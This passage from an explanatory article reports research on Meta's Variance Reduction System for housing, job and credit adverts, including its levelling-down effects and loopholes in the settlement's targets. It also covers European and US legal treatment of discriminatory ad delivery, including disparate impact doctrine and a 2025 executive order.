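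With VRS on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. For the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advert in four of six tests. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, where a system narrows a gap by giving one group less without giving the other more. Each pair of adverts ran on two separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but competition from other advertisers may have differed between the audiences and affected individual results.

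The researchers also criticise the terms of the settlement. The targets count views instead of people, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also count every advert equally, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers say the terms allow this, but they don't claim that Meta has done it.

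The settlement covers only housing, but Meta said it would also apply VRS to job and credit adverts, ProPublica reported. Imana and colleagues found that VRS had little effect on those adverts. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for their hair advert without VRS, 43–44% when they declared it as a housing advert, and 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit advert.

They also tried a simpler remedy, dividing the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate campaign for each group. In most tests this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of views, and the method uses protected attributes even more openly than VRS, because someone has to sort people by race and gender before the advert runs.

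### The law on delivery

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job adverts to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and classed the practice as indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral system puts one group at a disadvantage. Unlike a court, neither body can issue decisions that bind Meta.

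The closest US equivalent is disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group. Without this doctrine, a tool like Special Ad Audiences is hard to challenge because it doesn't use gender, even though it can deliver 91% of an advert's views to women. In 2019 the US housing department proposed a defence for companies that could show their models did not rely on protected traits or close substitutes for them. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that their results showed this approach was flawed.

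In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order did not change the Fair Housing Act, and the government can still bring cases over the direct use of protected traits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* lists such use among its allegations against Meta. But the order makes another federal settlement based on who sees an advert less likely, and gives companies less reason to do more than delete the protected fields. A system like VRS could also draw complaints that it treats people differently by race, since it changes bids to shift views between racial groups.

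Court oversight of VRS was due to end on 27 June 2026. By early December there seemed to be no public confirmation of whether Meta still used it for housing adverts.
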